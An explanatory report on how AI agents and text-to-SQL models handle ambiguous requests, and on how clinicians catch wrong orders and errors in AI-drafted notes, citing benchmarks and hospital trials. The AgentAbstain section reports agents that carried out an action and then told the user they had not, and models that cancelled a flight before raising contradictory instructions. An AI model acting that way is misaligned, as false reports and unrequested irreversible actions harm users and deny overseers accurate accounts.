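GPT-6 Sol is better than GPT-5 at writing queries but got fewer right, apparently because it missed more of the ambiguities. GPT-5 did best by raising more possibilities, though every list it produced included some mistaken ones. Some of the mistaken possibilities that models raised were easy to rule out. For example, one model treated "year" as open-ended although the database had tables only for 2022 and 2023.

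An older test, *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), suggests that asking is a separate skill from writing queries. GPT-5 completed only 8.67% of tasks when it had to follow a set conversation and 17.00% when it could choose its own steps. The tasks were hard, with about four ambiguities each and a follow-up request. But GPT-5's success rate rose significantly when Huo and colleagues gave it the clarifying conversations that two other models had held. It could write many of the queries once it had the right information, but it was poor at getting it.

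### Agents that carry on regardless

Missing information is more dangerous when an agent can still finish the task, because the agent has less obvious reason to ask. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made versions of 48 computer tasks in which the goal, the background information or the rules were vague or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and tools. Agents asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of these versions in three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% in the fourth.

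| Version of the task | Agent finished | Agent followed the rules | Both | Estimated gain in "both" if someone had answered its questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 24.1 points |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2 points |

When the rules were missing, agents finished tasks as often as they did with complete instructions, but every finished task broke a rule that the user had meant to apply. These runs are close to valid but wrong actions. Answering the agents' questions would have helped very little because they rarely asked about the rules. But an agent can't be expected to guess every unstated rule, so the user or the organization has to state the important ones.

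Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested whether agents can tell when to stop, using 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and decline or ask about the other. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. On the pairs involving an ambiguous action, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33.3%, and the best score by any model was 53.3%.

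The threshold rule implies that an agent should decline more often when a mistake would be hard to undo. But on tasks they should have declined, the models refused at nearly the same rate whether the task would change something (63.0%) or only required a report (62.0%). In one case, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have declined, it carried out the action and then told the user it had not. It is safer for a hospital to have ordinary software block an irreversible action until every open question is answered.

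### The cost of asking

It is easy to make a model ask more often, but its questions may not be useful. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to clarify either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. If a doctor's order leaves the dose unclear, a system that asks "25 or 50 micrograms?" lets the doctor answer in one word instead of having to specify the dose again, as "Could you clarify the dose?" would require.

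A high rate of asking about vague instructions is weak evidence by itself that a system knows when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that its trained agent asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions. Other methods asked about vague instructions at similar rates but made noticeably different numbers of mistakes overall.

If ambiguity is rare, most of the assistant's questions will be needless, as with a judge's warnings. In an invented example, 40 of 1,000 draft orders are ambiguous, and the assistant asks about 85% of those and 15% of the clear ones. It asks 34 useful questions and 144 needless ones. The doctor may then start agreeing to whatever the assistant suggests.

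Declining has a similar drawback. Venkat and Anjali's company originally combined agreement with a checklist that penalized unsupported remarks anywhere in an answer. With that combined score, the system withheld 49.0% of the right answers on Spider, compared with 3.7% using agreement alone. It also withheld more of the wrong answers (54.8%, compared with 35.6%), but users who lose about half of their correct answers will probably find another way to get them.

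Users will also answer only so many questions. When Hu and colleagues limited OpenAI's o4-mini to one question per task, 31.5% of its queries were correct, compared with 43.7% when it could ask any number. Letting the simulated user pick from a list of interpretations gave 42.4% accuracy for about half the estimated effort of unlimited questions.

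## What must a person see to notice the error?

Even when the assistant asks no questions, the doctor still has to approve the order. The screen might show "Levothyroxine, 100 micrograms, once daily. Sign?" The doctor asked for 50, so the mistake is visible, but someone who expects the order to be right can sign without noticing the dose.

The software could instead add a cue that is hard to overlook, explain the order in a sentence, show what will happen if the order goes through, or make the doctor retype the dose. Hospitals have run large studies of confirmation, retyping and visual cues, mostly for wrong-patient orders. The evidence on showing consequences comes from programming.

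Researchers know little about how clinicians notice their own mistakes. Garrod and colleagues found only scattered answers in the papers they reviewed. Physicians said they usually noticed the error when they looked over the order after signing it. Nurses caught some errors because the order did not fit the patient's condition, or because a task they expected never appeared on their list.

### Clicking and retyping

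From December 2010 to June 2011, Adelman and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 4,028 clinicians in three groups. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, one group saw a box with the patient's name, gender and age when they opened the order screen, and could dismiss it with one click. Another group had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before they could open the order screen. The control group ordered as usual.

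Across 901,776 ordering sessions, the click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient retract-and-reorder event by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and retyping reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%). The intervals don't overlap, so retyping was clearly better.

A likely reason is that the click doesn't require the clinician to read anything. Most wrong-patient errors at Montefiore followed an interruption, after which a doctor may have one patient in mind and another patient's record on the screen. The software can detect this mismatch if the doctor types the initials of the patient in mind, but not if the doctor copies them from the screen, because then it only compares the record with itself. Even copying makes the doctor look at the name, though. In one study that Garrod and colleagues reviewed, clinicians said the retyping step had made them realize they were in the wrong record before the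 software flagged the error.

*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes an eight-week project in which near-miss wrong-patient orders fell by 35% after a hospital introduced retyping. It reports that retyping added 6.2 seconds to each session there, or 4.0 seconds for clinicians who knew the system well, compared with 6.6 seconds in Adelman's trial.

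Suppose 90 of every 100,000 sessions contain a wrong-patient event, about the rate in a later New York trial. A 40% reduction would prevent 36 of them. Retyping would add 6.6 seconds to each session, or about 183 hours in total, which is roughly five hours of clinicians' time for each event prevented. Patients benefit only if retyping also prevents the mistakes that nobody catches, which the trial could not count.

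A hospital could use the same method for doses, but the software would have to hide its draft, because a doctor who sees 100 in one box can copy it into the next. If the box is empty, a doctor who wants 50 will probably type 50, and the software can then stop the drafted order for 100. Doctors would find it tedious to do this for every field, so a hospital might require it only for high-risk drugs.

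### One record at a time

Hospitals can also limit clinicians to one open record, so that they can't switch to the wrong one. Official US guidance recommended this in 2016. A large New York health system tested it from October 2015 to April 2017 by randomly assigning 3,356 clinicians to a limit of one or four open records. Wrong-patient orders occurred in 90.7 of every 100,000 sessions with the one-record limit and 88.0 with the four-record limit (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.20).

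The two groups may have worked in much the same way, because clinicians who could open four records had only one open in 66.2% of their sessions. The emergency department provides a stronger test because clinicians there had only one record open in 34.5% of the unrestricted sessions. The error rates there were still nearly identical (157.8 with the limit and 161.3 without it).

The limit doesn't show clinicians anything new about the patient whose record is open. In *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026) report that clinicians in restricted systems worked around the limit by using colleagues' logins or giving orders aloud. The updated guidance no longer recommends it.

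### Photographs

Clinicians can see a patient's photograph at the top of the record without extra clicks. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues, 2020) examined 2,558,746 orders from a Boston emergency department. There were 133 wrong-patient events per 100,000 orders when the record had a photograph and 186 when it did not. After adjustment for differences between patients, clinicians and shifts, the odds of a wrong-patient event were 43% lower with a photograph.

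This was an observational study, so the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways. For example, staff photographed fewer of the sickest patients, and clinicians made fewer wrong-patient errors with those patients. This would make photographs look less useful than they are, and the estimated benefit did increase after adjusting for this and other factors. Other differences could have the opposite effect, since a patient who already has a photograph may be a regular visitor whom staff recognize anyway.

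Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found a similar pattern at three children's hospitals. Their figures imply 15.7 wrong-patient events per 100,000 sessions with a photograph and 30.1 without. Part of the gap arose because children in intensive care had more events and fewer photographs. After adjustment, the odds of an event were 40% lower with a photograph. The hospitals did not photograph babies under six months, so the study doesn't show whether pictures help clinicians tell newborns apart.

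Many newborns are recorded under the same first name, such as "Babygirl". Columbia University describes a 50-bed neonatal unit that began including the mother's first name, so "Babygirl Jackson" became "Wendysgirl Jackson". The odds of a wrong-patient event fell by 36%.

A randomized trial has since tested patient photographs. Its registry entry, reproduced in Syfrah (2018), lists 10,426 participants at three US medical centers. In one part of the trial, clinicians saw no photograph, a photograph in the banner at the top of the record, a photograph in a pop-up they had to dismiss, or photographs in both places. AHRQ's *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety* reports that all three arrangements with photographs significantly reduced wrong-patient orders. The banner worked about as well as the pop-up, and adding the pop-up to the banner didn't significantly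 reduce these orders further. AHRQ doesn't give the size of the reductions, but random assignment makes it much less likely that differences between patients explain them.

| What changed for the clinician | Type of study | Odds of a wrong-patient event |
|---|---|---|
| Click to confirm name, gender and age | Randomized | 16% lower |
| Retype initials, gender and age | Randomized | 40% lower |
| Only one record open at a time | Randomized | No significant difference |
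| Photograph, adult emergency department | Observational | 43% lower, adjusted |
| Photograph, children's hospitals | Observational | 40% lower, adjusted |
| Distinct names for newborns | Before and after | 36% lower |

The table doesn't show that photographs work better than retyping, because the studies took place in different hospitals and compared different groups. The way researchers count errors may also understate the value of a photograph. The photograph stays on the screen after the doctor signs, so it may help the doctor catch a mistake that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, which would add to the error count.

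A photograph can't show that a dose is wrong, but a similar cue might put the doctor's words, "50 micrograms", beside the drafted 100. For the patient who switched from baclofen tablets to liquid, the cue might read "Daily total: was 10 milligrams, now 15."

### Why doctors dismiss warnings

Clinicians who see too many pop-ups and other warnings pay less attention to each one, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites a systematic review in which doctors overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts, depending on the study. Of those overrides, 29.4% to 100% were appropriate.

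A high override rate can therefore reflect bad alerts rather than careless doctors. Liu and colleagues cite a rule-based system that generated an average of 4.8 remarks per patient, 85% of which required no action, so a doctor would usually have been right to ignore one.

The share of overrides that are appropriate can also mislead. In an invented example, a ward gets 1,000 alerts, 100 of them about real errors. Doctors act on 100 alerts, but only 20 of those are about real errors. Of the 900 alerts they override, 820 are false, so 91% of the overrides are appropriate. Yet the doctors have dismissed alerts about 80 of the 100 real errors. To find out whether its alerts work, a hospital should count how many of the real errors doctors act on.

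Liu and colleagues also did their own study of an alert system at a Taiwanese hospital. The system flagged only 2.28% of 438,558 prescriptions, usually because a drug had no matching diagnosis, and suggested a diagnosis to add. Over the year, the share of flagged prescriptions for which doctors accepted a suggestion fell from 72% to 51%. Fatigue may explain part of the fall, but the number of participating doctors also grew from 17 to 44, and acceptance varied by specialty, from 0% in rheumatology to 97% in ophthalmology. Accepting a suggestion usually meant adding a diagnosis to the record, which is not evidence that the drug was wrong. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the system.

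### A second pair of eyes

Hospitals often have two nurses check a dangerous drug before a patient gets it. Douglass and colleagues tested this practice in a randomized trial published in 2018, using 43 pairs of nurses, a simulated patient and two planted errors. When the error was a vial of the wrong drug, 54% of the nurses in the single-check group and 100% in the double-check group noticed it. When the error was a dose that did not match the patient's weight, the figures were 9% and 33%.

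The trial was small, and the difference for doses could be due to chance. Still, two-thirds of the double-checks missed the wrong dose. A nurse can find a wrong vial by reading the label but has to redo a calculation to find a wrong dose. To catch the levothyroxine error, the second person would also need to know what the doctor had asked for.

### Explaining the action in words

The person who made the request knows what they asked for, so software could describe the action in plain language and let them compare the two. But as with back-translation, a description may reassure people without helping them find the mistake.

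An explanation can also repeat the ambiguity that caused the error. Software might describe the warfarin query with the missing brackets as "patients who take warfarin or aspirin and are over 65". This description follows the order of the code and sounds exactly like the request, so the doctor will approve it.

A better description would be "all warfarin patients, whatever their age, plus aspirin patients over 65", because "whatever their age" exposes the mistake. But the explanation's designer has to anticipate which details readers will misunderstand, and a longer query may need so many such phrases that the doctor stops reading.

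### Showing a case on which the answers differ

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, shows programmers what their program would do with particular inputs. As Lahiri describes it, the system works in four steps:

1. A language model writes several programs for the same request, along with some possible tests.
2. The system runs the programs and gives priority to tests on which they disagree.
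3. The user marks each test as right, wrong or undefined.
4. The system discards programs that contradict the user's answers.

In Lahiri's example, a user asks for the elements that two lists share. For [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the proposed answer is [2, 3], and the user accepts it. For [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], the proposed answer is [2, 2]. The user rejects it, which shows that the result should contain each element only once. The user may not have thought about repeats when making the request, but can recognize the wrong answer when they see it.

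In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 40% of AI-written code without TiCoder and 84% with it. They also reported less mental effort with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems instead of the developers' own work. Some of the improvement may have come from TiCoder discarding wrong programs, which would have left the developers with fewer mistakes to find.

People who can't program can use this method too. In a 2023 study that Zhong and Klein helped run, non-programmers labeled database queries without seeing them. They read a question and a small database, then chose the answer they thought was correct from the results of different queries. Their labels were right about 75% of the time, the same accuracy as the experts who wrote the original queries for Spider.

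The small database must contain the right cases. Suppose a model proposes three queries for the doctor's question about warfarin and aspirin, and we give them invented probabilities.

| Query | Probability | Includes Farouk, 54, on warfarin? | Includes Dunn, 58, on aspirin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age limit applies to both drugs | 0.4 | No | No |
| Age limit applies only to aspirin | 0.4 | Yes | No |
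| No age limit | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |

To compare possible databases, we can calculate how much the doctor's choice would tell us. If *P*(*r*) is the total probability of the queries that return result *r*, the expected information in bits is

$$I=-\sum_r P(r)\log_2 P(r)$$

If the database contains only Dunn, the two possible results have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, so the doctor's choice between them gives 0.72 bits of information. If it contains only Farouk, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, and the choice gives 0.97 bits. If it contains both patients, each of the three queries returns a different list, so the doctor's choice identifies the right query and gives 1.52 bits. The doctor only has to decide whether the list should contain nobody, only Farouk, or both patients.

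This method requires at least one correct candidate. If all three queries include prescriptions that ended years ago, they will return the same result for every patient with such a prescription, and nothing will lead the software to include one of these patients in the database. The doctor will then choose the best of three wrong queries. A "none of these" option would help only if the example happened to reveal the problem.

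Software could present some orders in the same way. A restaurant could show a customer two pictures, one with avocado on both vegan bowls and one with avocado on only one. Prescribing software could show 50 and 100 micrograms of levothyroxine side by side and make the doctor choose, with neither selected in advance. This would probably catch more errors than asking the doctor to approve 100, because the doctor could not accept a default. But none of these studies tested this on drug orders, and the software would need some reason to offer 50 as the alternative.

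### Do doctors catch errors in AI drafts?

Most AI drafts that doctors now review are consultation notes rather than orders. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 California physicians rated 356 drafts from their own 2024 appointments. They found that 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error with a risk of serious harm. One draft gave an improper drug dose, and another included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

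Physicians found these errors when researchers asked them to look, so the figure doesn't include any they missed. It also doesn't show how carefully they read drafts on an ordinary day. The software's vendor had editing data for 960 notes, and physicians had left 143 of those (14.9%) unchanged. If serious errors were as common in the unchanged notes as in the rated ones, about eight of the 143 would have contained one. The true number may be lower, since physicians may have left those notes alone because they were right.

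The amount of editing is a poor measure of whether doctors catch errors. Correcting a dose from 100 to 50 changes one word of a 300-word note, while a doctor who rewrites half the note for style may leave the wrong dose in place. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that studies of AI-drafted replies to patients commonly used measures of this kind. In one, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians used the draft as a starting point for 58% of 919 replies. That figure shows whether they found the drafts useful, not whether they caught the errors in them.

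Doctors' own reports suggest they review drafts very differently. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British general practitioners who used AI to write notes, and 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or less.

A few studies come closer to measuring what reviewers catch. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, cites a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, and a fluent AI summary may give a reader less reason to be suspicious. The review also says that missing information may be especially hard to spot, as it was for the model judges.

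*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a small but direct test in which six physicians each wrote a note from the same AI draft, which falsely said that staff had applied a splint and a dressing. Five physicians removed the false statement, and the least experienced one left it in. A single error can't establish a detection rate, and a treatment that never happened may be easier to notice than a plausible but wrong dose.

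Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) point out in *From authoring to editing* that relying on a doctor's review assumes both that the doctor can find the errors and that the review takes place. They argue that the published evidence addresses neither assumption. That is slightly too strong, given the small studies above, but the largest studies did measure other things. One evaluation of 8,581 clinicians, for example, found that those who adopted AI note-writing saved an average of 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled time, but it did not measure whether they caught the software's mistakes.

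None of these studies measured how often doctors notice a wrong order that an AI has drafted. The results for notes may not apply to orders. An order has only a few fields, so a doctor can read all of it in seconds. But it also leaves out the context that, in a note, might show that the doctor wanted a low starting dose.

Raka and colleagues suggest training doctors on simulated consultations with planted errors, and researchers could use the same setup to compare approval screens. Each doctor would give an instruction, then see a faulty draft with a Sign button, an empty dose box, the doctor's own words beside the draft, or a choice between two doses. Adelman's trial needed about 900,000 sessions because real wrong-patient errors are rare. About 80 planted errors per screen would usually be enough to distinguish a 60% detection rate from an 80% one, if the cases were independent.

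Such a test would also need many correct drafts, both to count how often doctors reject a correct one and to keep errors rare. A doctor who finds a mistake in every fifth draft will read more carefully than one who hasn't seen a mistake for a month.
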